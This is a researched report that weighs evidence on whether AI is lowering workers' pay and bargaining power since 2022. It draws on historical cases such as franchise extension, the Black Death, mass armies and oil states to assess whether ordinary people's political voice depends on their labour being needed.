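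Even when an employer has no duty to bargain over the decision to replace workers, it must usually bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. But the union has little leverage once the decision is made. The duty to bargain also doesn't require the employer to agree to the union's terms, and it helps only workers with a union, roughly one in ten in the United States.

As of early 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces these rules, had not ruled on lay-offs caused by AI. The actors' union brought a test case in May 2025, accusing Llama Productions of replacing performers' work with AI without bargaining. But some unions were withdrawing novel cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees would set a bad precedent. Unions have therefore relied more on contracts. In Las Vegas, for example, the Culinary Union won contract terms that give extra severance pay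 to workers who lose their jobs to technology and require employers to bargain over AI.

### Did technology or policy weaken workers?

Estlund and the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) disagree about why American workers lost leverage before generative AI. Estlund argues that employers gained more ways to replace their staff. Since the 1970s large companies have moved cleaning, security, logistics and manufacturing to contractors, overseas suppliers and independent workers, and machines have taken over other tasks. She calls the result a "replacement-threat effect", and compares it to the way a non-union firm may raise pay to keep a union out. The effect is largest for people without advanced training, because they are easiest to replace. Estlund presents this as a hypothesis she has not tested.

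Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer take the opposite view in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They blame deliberate policy choices, such as letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value, and think talk about technology distracts from those choices.

Mengano estimates that technology, trade and outsourcing contributed little to the decline in workers' bargaining share, which supports the EPI. This is a problem for Estlund, whose main example is outsourcing. When an employer can replace a whole job at a fixed price, pay stops following productivity, which would appear as a lower bargaining share in Mengano's data. If replacement threats had been the main cause of the decline, technology and outsourcing should have mattered more in his results.

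Leduc and Liu's estimate that automation caused half of the fall in the labour share supports the opposite view, but it comes from a model without data on automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding on wage inequality is stronger evidence, but it mostly measures jobs that machines took over, and wage inequality is different from bargaining power. Technology may therefore have done more to remove good jobs than to weaken the bargaining power of workers who kept them.

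The two positions also overlap. A court ruling allows employers to threaten strikers with permanent replacement, and trade policy helped make overseas suppliers a realistic alternative. Even if policy explains most of the past, the EPI's evidence comes from decades when few machines could do an office worker's whole job. Unions had also weakened by the time generative AI arrived, so fewer workers can now negotiate the protections that the writers and dockworkers won.

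## What pay and job-changing data show since 2022

If the threat of replacement holds pay down, pay should lag in jobs that AI could do, even if few people lose those jobs. US data since the release of ChatGPT partly fit this prediction. Azar and colleagues found lower pay and fewer job changes in occupations exposed to AI, with no detectable fall in employment. Payroll records, however, suggest that firms have hired fewer young people and left base pay alone.

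### Comparing jobs inside one firm

Azar and colleagues gave each occupation a fixed exposure score from zero to one, based on the tasks it involved before ChatGPT. Half of the workers in their official data are in occupations that score above 0.52.

The study uses two datasets and covers only knowledge industries, such as finance, information and professional services. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an official survey, gives median hourly pay by occupation and industry from 2018 to 2025. Revelio, a data company, collects people's online résumés and professional profiles, and its records show their job changes up to June 2026. Revelio estimates starting pay for each new position from job advertisements, salary-sharing websites, visa applications and a household survey.

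Revelio's records allow comparisons within a single firm. Suppose an insurer employs claims clerks, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and building inspectors, whose work is not. If the insurer freezes everyone's pay, the comparison shows no difference between the two groups. If starting pay rises by 4 per cent for inspectors and 1 per cent for clerks, the three-point difference counts towards the estimate. Azar and colleagues also removed changes common to everyone in the same city and allowed jobs suited to remote work to follow a separate trend. The official survey does not identify firms, so they used it to compare occupations within the same industry.

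The table compares a heavily exposed occupation (the 90th percentile) with a lightly exposed one (the 10th).

| Outcome | Difference after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, official survey, 2024 | 6.7% lower |
| Median hourly pay, official survey, 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Starting pay, 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Moves from one job straight to another | 28.8% fewer |
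| Moves from a job into lasting non-employment | No detectable change |
| Employment, official survey | No detectable change |

Starting pay should react sooner than median pay, because firms can offer less to newcomers without cutting anyone's wage. By 2026 starting pay was 7.5 per cent lower in heavily exposed junior positions and 3.2 per cent lower in mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, so the fall was not limited to new graduates.

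Exposure also lowered starting pay by more than twice as much at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50. Large firms may find it easier to install AI, or to threaten credibly to install it, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why less quitting suggests more monopsony power

Azar and colleagues also measured the separation elasticity, the percentage change in the number of people leaving a firm when its pay rises by 1 per cent. If 100 people leave a company each year, a 1 per cent pay cut would cause five more to leave at an elasticity of −5, but only three more at −3. The company loses fewer workers in the second case, so it has more monopsony power.

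Firms sometimes raise pay because people are leaving, which would distort the estimate. Azar and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's pay from what it offered in other occupations. In the most exposed fifth of the distribution, the elasticity shrank from −5.2 before ChatGPT to −2.9 afterwards. It shrank by a smaller amount for less exposed workers.

A standard formula uses these elasticities to estimate how far a worker's marginal product exceeds her wage. If pay affects recruitment as strongly as it affects departures, the gap as a share of the wage is 1/(2 × the size of the elasticity). For the most exposed group, that gap grew from about 10 to 17 per cent. A worker who added $60 of output an hour would have earned about $54.70 before and $51.30 after. Azar and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration because it assumes that firms set wages without bargaining and that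 workers care only about pay.

Even after the change, the most exposed workers reacted more strongly to pay than the least exposed. Employers seem to have gained power mainly over people who used to leave readily for better offers. Azar and colleagues add that employers' power need not have changed independently. If AI reduces demand for certain tasks, other firms make fewer offers to people who do them, and those people are less likely to quit, whatever their employer pays.

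### How far the size of the pay gap can be trusted

The direction of Azar and colleagues' result is more certain than its size. In the official data, they gave extra weight to occupations whose exposure was unusual for their type, to make heavily and lightly exposed occupations more alike in other ways. With these weights, the pay gap averaged 4.6 per cent after 2022. It falls to about 1.3 per cent without them and rises to nearly 7 per cent with a different weighting formula. The effect of exposure on starting pay is similarly sensitive, falling by more than half if every combination of firm, occupation and city counts equally.

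The official survey is also poorly suited to tracking change. Dey and Handwerker wrote in *Longitudinal data from the Occupational Employment Statistics survey* (2016), a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, that the published estimates "are not designed for making comparisons over time". California's employment department also discourages such comparisons, partly because survey procedures change (*OEWS Wages*). A change that affected every occupation equally would not distort a comparison between occupations, but redefining an occupation could. Azar and colleagues merged categories to keep definitions consistent. Their better defence is that advertised pay, which comes from job postings, not the survey, also fell.

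*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo, based its pay estimates on the official survey. They called an occupation highly exposed if people had used Anthropic's Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven of the 321 occupations they could match met this threshold, covering about 5.8 million workers. Real pay in these occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in other occupations after 2023, again with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimated the loss at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 per worker.

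This estimate is much weaker than Azar and colleagues'. With a cutoff of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the gap falls to 1.9 per cent. With a cutoff of 0.6, it is 1.7 per cent and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok interpret the three results as a gradient in which heavier use lowers pay more, but the largest effect is at the middle cutoff of 0.5.

The paper's own list of occupations also shows a smaller change. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell by 0.9 per cent across the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4 per cent across all 321. Customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the highly exposed workers, gained 2.6 per cent. The headline figure also covers 2025 and compares pay with the average for 2015 to 2022, so it could include a fall in exposed occupations' relative pay that happened before ChatGPT existed.

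Some of Edlich and Slok's results cannot come from the comparison they describe. They report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, although none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. They may have used the exposure score itself in those calculations, in which case the estimates would be for a jump from no use of AI to complete use. No occupation scores above 0.75, so if the 6.7 per cent figure is on the same scale, it overstates the loss in every real job.

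The cutoff also puts some affected workers in the comparison group. Translators score 0.43 and so count as lightly exposed, though people like Čermoch already correct machine drafts for a living. Translators' real pay fell by 2.0 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while their number grew. Writers and authors score 0.25, and their real pay fell by 12.7 per cent. Insurance claims clerks, whose work resembles Ana's, score 0.15, and their real pay rose by 1.2 per cent.

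Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points to another doubt. Data centre construction has increased demand for electricians and building workers, which may have raised pay in the less exposed group. This matters less for Azar and colleagues, because their comparison is within knowledge industries, which employ few electricians.

The Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth across 205 occupations since autumn 2022. Average weekly pay in computer systems design rose by 16.7 per cent over the period, against 7.5 per cent nationally. But averages can rise because firms stop hiring beginners. If a team has two juniors on $1,000 a week and two seniors on $2,000, losing one junior raises its average pay by 11 per cent even though nobody got a raise.

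### Young workers

Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier.

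Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent overall. The gap among the young came mainly from fewer hires rather than more departures. Azar and colleagues found no detectable change in total employment, which is consistent with a large fall in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 because they are a small part of most occupations.

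The two studies are harder to reconcile on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted headcount rather than base pay. ADP records actual earnings, while Revelio's starting pay is partly estimated, so the payroll result deserves more weight. Both could still be right, because a firm that hires five graduates instead of ten will probably choose the strongest, and their average pay could hold up even if the same person would now get a lower offer. Azar and colleagues found that differences in education, experience and demographics explained little of the fall in starting pay, but résumés do not show everything employers look for.

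If ADP's records are the better guide, the bargaining models need to be interpreted differently. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of rigid pay predicts that employers who cannot lower wages will cut jobs instead. Firms may not want to pay a new graduate less than last year's hires, and they can avoid doing so by leaving the position empty.

### Fear of replacement

The threat of being replaced by AI can affect workers who never lose their jobs, if they believe it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25 per cent among those who used AI at work and 18 per cent among those who did not. In a 2024 New York Fed survey,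 respondents saw an average 13 per cent chance of losing a job for any reason within one year.

Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with different exposure to AI and found no statistically significant change in job postings or in moves from work into unemployment. The results were precise enough to rule out large-scale displacement.

Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher expected chance of job loss. The more fearful half of users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or technology design, while the less fearful half were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do a central part of their job learn how replaceable they are. But people whose jobs suit AI would also use it more, so their fear could accurately reflect the risk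 they face.

The idea that fear of job loss lowers pay is still a guess. Axios suggested that executives' talk of replacing staff could discourage people from asking for raises or changing jobs, and quoted a JPMorgan strategist who said that workers in exposed sectors were more desperate to keep their jobs. Hartley and colleagues did not ask about pay demands. The fall in job-to-job moves could reflect fear, since new recruits may be laid off first, but it could equally reflect a shortage of offers.

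### Automating and assisting

Exposure scores combine uses of AI that should push pay in opposite directions. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them.

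*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), a working paper from the think tank Equitable Growth, applies the same distinction between automating and assisting use to pay. In its regression, 1 per cent more automating use was associated with 2.3 per cent lower hourly pay, and 1 per cent more assisting use with 2.5 per cent higher pay. These associations nearly cancel out, so total exposure is only weakly linked to pay. The ten occupations that lean most towards assisting use pay $55 an hour on average, against $33 for the ten that lean most towards automating use.

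These figures show pay levels at one point in time, not changes in pay. Software developers and university teachers earned more than clerks long before Claude existed, and controls for education and job content may not capture the whole difference. Occupations with a lot of automating use also tend to have a lot of assisting use, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks, both of whom lost routine tasks to computers in the decades before generative AI. Accounting clerks lost the simpler part of their work, so the job required more expertise, and their pay rose while their number fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part, which opened the job to more people, and their pay fell while their number grew. On this account,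 AI weakens workers' bargaining position most when it takes over the tasks that had kept other people from doing their jobs.

### Interest rates, remote work and the pandemic

ChatGPT appeared as US interest rates were rising, firms were settling into remote work, and the post-pandemic hiring boom was ending. Each of these changes may have hit office work harder than other work. Postings on the job site Indeed fell year on year for almost four years, until September 2026 (Berger, 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*). A slump like that would reduce job changes even without AI.

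Interest rates are the easiest of these explanations to test. If higher rates led a company to cut back, Azar and colleagues' comparison within firms would remove the effect, unless the company cut exposed jobs first. To address that possibility, they controlled for national year-to-year changes in each occupation's pay, and the estimated effect of exposure on starting pay grew by more than half. This test is cleaner, but its evidence is narrower because it relies on small differences between detailed jobs within the same occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

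Remote work explains little of the pay gap in the official data. Leaving it out of the analysis makes the estimated effect of AI exposure about a fifth larger, though the estimate for starting pay becomes slightly smaller.

The pandemic is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths around 2020, though by November 2022 the two groups were roughly back to their earlier relative position. The researchers' estimates also shrink when they control for education, which could mean that something else hurt graduates, or that AI affects graduates because it is good at what universities teach. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

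Many of these studies also use the same measures. Edlich and Slok, Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues all use data on conversations with Claude, one of several such products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Azar and colleagues use the same scores of what language models could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues chose the version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* lists a chatbot's ability to assess its own capabilities accurately among the assumptions behind such scores.

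### The labour share and the view from the European Central Bank

If the figures for 2000, 2018 and 2026 are comparable, the US labour share fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year both before and after 2018, reaching 52.8 per cent in 2026. Generative AI arrived midway through the second period and has not visibly changed the pace.

Labour's share probably fell again in the third quarter, when labour cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent. If prices rose at 2 per cent a year, the share dropped by nearly 0.4 points in three months. That is faster than the long-run pace, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. AI could be adding to older causes of the decline, such as weaker unions and work moving abroad, without a visible effect on the total share.

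On 13 October 2026 Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, said that AI was limiting workers' bargaining power over wages, according to iTnews' *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power*. WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported that he expected growing use of AI in European firms to weaken workers' position and their finances. In a July speech on the ECB website, he said that when technology lets the same workers produce more, how much their income rises depends on their bargaining power. Lane's remarks are a forecaster's judgement about Europe, whereas the pay studies described here are American.

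### The threat model against the data

The data support some predictions of the threat model and not others.

| Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pay lags in exposed jobs without lay-offs | Found in starting and advertised pay by Azar and colleagues, but not in base pay by Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| People get fewer good offers, so they move less and react less to pay | Supported by Azar and colleagues |
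| Pay lags even where nobody uses AI | Weak support: a smaller fall where no worker lists AI skills |
| Firms advertise more jobs, because a machine can fill those that people do not | Not supported: Hartley and colleagues found no significant change in postings |
| The threat holds pay back most in booms | Untested, because hiring was weak for most of the period |

Azar and colleagues used the skills people list on their profiles as a sign of whether a workplace used AI. They found that exposure to AI lowered starting pay where no workers listed AI skills, and lowered it more than two and a half times as much where some did. That is the pattern one would expect if actual use of AI caused most of the drop and the threat of it caused some. The evidence is indirect, because a firm can use AI without any employee mentioning it.

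The fall in advertised pay also suggests that much of the effect happens before anyone bargains. An employer can post a lower wage without threatening to replace the applicant with AI. It may expect enough people to accept because other employers have cut their offers too.

All the studies that track pay over time compare exposed workers with less exposed ones, so their results exclude any effect that AI has on both groups equally. Very different changes in the two groups' pay would produce the same 4.9 per cent gap.

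| Change in exposed workers' pay | Change in less exposed workers' pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 4.9% | No change | 4.9% |
| Rises 2.0% | Rises 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Falls 10.0% | Falls 5.4% | 4.9% |

In the second case everyone is better off, but exposed workers have gained less. In the third, people leaving exposed occupations have crowded into other jobs and lowered pay there, as Schlogl and Sumner predicted, so the gap captures only about half of what exposed workers lost. A comparison between occupations captures less of AI's effect the more AI weakens everyone's alternatives.

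## Whether political voice depends on scarce labour

The political part of the argument about AI is that ordinary people gained a say in government partly because others needed their labour, and that they will lose it as that need shrinks. Pay data cannot test this, so the evidence comes from plagues, revolts, wars and oil booms, which changed how much rulers needed the people they ruled.

Labour can be plentiful and still be necessary. Suppose a king collects 2 coins a year from each of a million farm workers, although the land needs only 900,000 of them. No worker can bargain for better terms, because 100,000 others could take her place. But the king loses his whole income if they all stop work or refuse to pay. A surplus of workers therefore removes each worker's leverage but not the group's. AI that could do all the work would remove both, so the history of surplus farm labour may understate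 AI's political effects.

### Three routes from work to voice

People's work can give them a voice in government in three ways:

- Rulers need what workers produce and the taxes they pay. Forcing millions of unwilling people to pay is expensive, so a government has reason to keep them content.
- Workers can strike. A stoppage that halts trains or power stations puts pressure on ministers as well as employers.
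- Armies need recruits. A government that asks millions of men to risk their lives may have to offer them something in return.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that soldiers, police and officials can refuse orders. This check does not depend on how many people can refuse, since even a dictator with a small army needs the soldiers to obey. AI could weaken all of these constraints. Taxes on AI firms could replace taxes on wages, AI could keep some services running during a strike, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do part of the work of police and soldiers.

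### The vote as a promise made under threat of revolt

The best-known economic explanation for the extension of the vote rests on the threat of revolt, not on the value of labour. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) concluded that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them because the elites feared revolution and had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

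Suppose 10 rich people govern 90 poor ones. The poor earn 10 each and the rich earn 110 each, which makes 2,000 in total. The government can tax at most half of all income, because people would hide their earnings from a higher rate. It shares the proceeds equally among all 100 people. At the maximum rate, a poor person would keep 5 and receive 10, for a total of 15. A revolt would destroy 46 per cent of the economy and leave 1,080 for the poor to share, or 12 each.

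The rich would prefer to pay the tax only in years when a revolt is possible. If that is every second year, the poor average 12.5 and have no reason to revolt. If it is one year in ten, they average 10.5 and would do better to revolt while they can. In that case, giving the poor the vote can prevent a revolt, because they are the majority and will keep taxes high in calm years too, whereas everyone knows that handouts will stop when the danger passes.

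| Situation | Poor person's own income | Average with handouts in dangerous years | After a revolt | With the vote | What the elite has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt possible every second year | 10 | 12.5 | 12 | 15 | Give handouts |
| Revolt possible one year in ten | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 15 | Extend the vote |
| Every second year, after AI moves income to the rich | 6 | 9.5 | 12 | 13 | Extend the vote |
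| As above, but a revolt would leave only a quarter of the economy | 6 | None needed | 5.6 | 13 | Nothing |

Acemoglu and Robinson's model is not about AI, but it implies that the poor's claim to the vote could get stronger as their labour loses value. If AI cuts what the poor earn and adds the difference to the incomes of the rich, the poor have more to gain from a revolt. The threat of revolt disappears only if revolt becomes hopeless or ruinous, for example because AI systems help the police to stop it. In the model, political voice therefore depends more on control of force than on demand for workers.

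Numbers matter because the vote would be worthless as a promise of redistribution if the poor were a minority. Better organisation can delay democracy, because a working class that can often threaten revolt can trust the elite to keep redistributing income even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced a welfare state in the nineteenth century but did not become a full democracy until 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote sooner.

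The governments of South Korea and Taiwan also made concessions without giving up power. Under the threat of communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter by 1953. Both societies remained fairly equal and did not democratise until much later.

Britain's reforms fit the theory that elites extend the vote to avoid revolution well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, followed a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park. Employers need fewer workers in a downturn, so this timing is a problem for the idea that political voice comes from scarce labour. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that people have less to lose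 by rebelling in a recession.

The 1867 reform fits poorly with some historians' alternative explanation, that political parties extended the vote because they were competing for votes. The Conservatives, who passed the reform, were strongest in the countryside, but they enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, and they lost the next election. Votes for women are better evidence that people can gain a political voice without a serious threat of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British campaigners for women's suffrage never posed such a threat, and they attribute women's right to vote mostly to changing social values.

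Revolt is also an unreliable way to win reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that, in most cases, some large demonstrations produced no obvious reform. The theory is unsettled too. Acemoglu and Robinson have corrected their main proposition about when elites extend the vote, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

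After the reforms, the British government spent far more on ordinary people. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute such changes to the new voters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that countries also adopted mass schooling because they needed educated workers to compete. If voters were responsible, public schools could survive the arrival of AI, but if employers' needs were, governments might lose interest in paying for them. Both reasons were present in Britain, so we cannot tell from its history which was responsible.

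### What happened when labour became scarce

Scarce labour does not always bring workers more freedom. The Black Death killed perhaps 30 to 60 per cent of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century but left the land untouched, so labour became scarce. Over the following centuries, the obligations of serfs, peasants who owed their landlords work and could not freely leave, shrank in western Europe but grew heavier in the east.

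The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that labour scarcity encourages landlords to use force, because it makes free workers expensive. Other scholars argued that scarcity weakened coercion, because peasants could leave for empty farms or town workshops. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that the same scarcity had preceded opposite outcomes. According to Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), he rejected all claims that the ratio of land to labour determined the fate of serfdom.

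Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, showed how both effects of scarcity could operate at once. In their model, a landlord lowers a peasant's outside option by spending money on guards, courts or threats that make it worse for her to leave, so she accepts terms she would otherwise refuse.

Force is most profitable when peasants work hard. Suppose a landlord pays a peasant only when the harvest succeeds, and by spending 3 a year on threats he can pay her 5 less for each good harvest. If she works hard and the harvest succeeds in eight years out of ten, he saves an average of 4 a year, which is more than the threats cost. If she makes little effort and it succeeds in only four years out of ten, he saves 2 a year, which is less than they cost.

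When workers are scarce, less grain reaches the market and its price rises. The landlord then wants more work from each peasant, which makes force more profitable. But scarcity also raises what peasants could earn elsewhere. This makes hard work more expensive to obtain, so the landlord settles for less of it and has less use for force. Coercion grows if scarcity raises the price of grain by more than it raises peasants' outside options.

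Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this explains the difference between western and eastern Europe. In the west, peasants could leave for other work, including in the towns. In the east, towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand kept the price of grain high.

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, studied thousands of serf labour contracts from Estonia and found that plagues that made workers scarce increased the work serfs had to do. The increase was larger where serfs had poor outside options and landlords had more monopsony power. This is good evidence that scarcity can hurt workers who cannot leave, although it comes from one region where landlords were already powerful.

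Landlords also had to cooperate, and *Labor Markets After the Black Death* (Peters 2010) connects serfdom in eastern Europe and the Middle East with collusion between them. A landlord who has lost a few workers may respect an agreement not to poach his neighbour's, but one who has lost half of them may have to poach or let his crops rot. Collusion was therefore hardest to maintain where the most people had died.

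The political effects of the plague may have lasted for centuries. Dittmar and Bosshart found in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* that self-government advanced in western German cities after the plague but not in eastern ones, though the two groups had developed similarly before it. In German-speaking Europe, the places hit hardest by the plague were more likely to adopt local elections by 1500. They also gave fewer votes to the Conservative Party, which opposed democracy, in 1871 and to the Nazis in the early 1930s. Plague deaths were close to random once proximity to trade routes is taken into account, so earlier differences between places probably do not explain the pattern. But much else happened in those centuries, so the link is hard to trace step by step.

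The European record therefore suggests that scarce labour brings voice only when workers have somewhere to go and their masters cannot stop them from leaving. If AI ends scarcity, both of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's effects reverse, so workers have fewer alternatives but employers also gain less by forcing them to work. People whose labour nobody wants may be at greater risk of neglect than of serfdom.

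China shows that scarce labour can raise pay without bringing workers the vote. The strikes and minimum-wage rises of 2010 left the Communist Party's monopoly of power intact. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this could be because unrest was frequent enough for workers to expect concessions to continue, or because revolt was so dangerous for workers that the Party did not fear it. Migrant workers had no vote to protect their gains when pay growth later slowed.

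### Armies that needed recruits

From the late eighteenth century, European states began to replace mercenaries with conscripts. The economists Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites then had to make ordinary people willing to fight. To do so, elites provided more public services, took less for themselves and promoted a shared national identity, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017).

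Technology determined how long this need lasted. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) examines thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made it possible to move and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The French Revolution, often associated with the first citizen army, had little effect on the level of mobilisation.

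Countries both with and without oil became more democratic on average after 1976, even as mass armies became obsolete, according to the data that Andersen and Ross (2014) used in *The Big Oil Change*. This suggests that political voice does not depend mainly on the need for soldiers. The need for recruits may have helped people to win rights, but they did not lose those rights when that need passed.

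This evidence is encouraging about AI only up to a point. Governments that needed fewer soldiers still needed workers and taxpayers, so only one source of popular leverage weakened. They also needed their remaining soldiers to obey orders. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, army units revolted as the old regime collapsed. Weapons that operate themselves may remove the risk of mutiny that a government faces with even a small human army.

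### States that live on oil

Governments that live on oil revenue are the nearest existing case of rulers who do not need workers. Political scientists call them rentier states because their income comes from a resource instead of taxes on their people's work. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how oil protects authoritarian rulers. Oil revenue lets them keep taxes low and public spending high, which reduces the pressure for democracy. They also spend heavily on the armed forces, who silence their opponents. People in such a country can live comfortably and still have little political voice.

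Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the evidence for this "resource curse". Countries with oil may be less democratic because of their history or institutions rather than their oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data going back to 1800 and statistical methods that remove fixed differences between countries, and found no sign that oil had made countries less democratic.

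Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and concluded that the challenge was right only about the years before the 1970s. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. During the 1970s most oil-exporting countries in the developing world seized those companies' assets, and the money began to go to governments. The change is hard to see in long historical data because few countries produced much oil for most of the period. Only four produced at least $100 worth per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

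Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person. When Andersen and Ross counted only producers of at least $500 per person, the gap was fivefold. After filling in missing data statistically, the political scientist Lall also found that Haber and Menaldo's data supported a negative effect of oil on democracy.

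Falling oil production provides a further test. Andersen and colleagues followed 36 countries whose output peaked and then declined for at least a decade. The countries' democracy scores were level before the peak and rose afterwards. Fifteen years after the peak, the scores were about 9 percentage points higher than the trend among oil producers would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue began to fall within about a year of the peak, and both electoral competition and protests for democracy increased.

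This is the strongest evidence that a government's need for its people affects how it treats them. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling the relationship causal, because other events could have coincided with the peaks. Even after their peaks, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

The oil evidence has limited implications for AI, partly because it mostly concerns whether dictatorships become democracies. Canada and the United States have been major oil producers for decades without becoming dictatorships, and Denmark had the highest democracy score among the 36 countries with declining oil output. A country that already has elections and strong parties may therefore be able to stay democratic even with a large non-wage income.

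Second, the effect appeared only when governments collected the money. If private companies keep most of the profit from AI, a government will still have to tax somebody. It may depend on a few companies for revenue, which would give those companies political influence, but that is a different problem from having a ruler who lives on oil revenue. A country that buys its AI from abroad might collect very little of the profit and still need its own people's taxes.

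Third, oil states still need people to run hospitals, schools and police forces, and AI could replace some of those workers too. The oil evidence may therefore overstate the danger for established democracies and understate it for a dictatorship that can automate its security forces.

### The AI arguments, premise by premise

Most discussion of AI and democracy is about deepfakes, bots and distrust. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that this discussion overlooks the underlying balance of power. Several recent arguments address this balance, but they depend on different premises.

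Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, make the least demanding assumptions. They argue that AI could threaten democracy by increasing inequality. Rich people and companies could buy more influence, and people who lost out could become discontented with the political system. Neither effect requires AI to replace most workers. A fall in pay for a large group might be enough, and so might a boom that enriched only the owners of AI.

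The first of these premises has some support. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that demand for computing has concentrated capital and that the technology sector has become more interested in shaping rules in its own favour (regulatory capture). But forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely, and most people seem optimistic about AI's overall effect, so widespread discontent is still a prediction.

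In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, inequality increases the pressure for democracy, because the poor have more to gain from revolt. The two theories are compatible if discontent weakens whatever system is in place, whether dictatorship or democracy. The speed of economic change may also matter. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, doubts whether democratic institutions could cope with growth of 30 per cent a year and double-digit unemployment.

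Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a more ambitious argument based on the oil states:

1. AI will be able to replace human labour across the economy.
2. States and companies will then earn most of their income from AI and will not need people for revenue.
3. Investing in people will no longer bring a return, so powerful institutions will stop doing it.

The first premise, about technology, is not yet true. Employment data since 2022 show fewer openings for young people in jobs exposed to AI but no general replacement of workers. The second depends on taxes and ownership, because governments can choose what they tax and people can own shares in AI companies. The oil evidence supports the third only for states that were already undemocratic. In a democracy, politicians also spend money on people to win votes, and they have that incentive whether or not the spending makes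 anyone more productive.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that the balance of power in a democracy is premised on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. That leverage could explain how democracies began without explaining what sustains them now, as the history of mass armies suggests.

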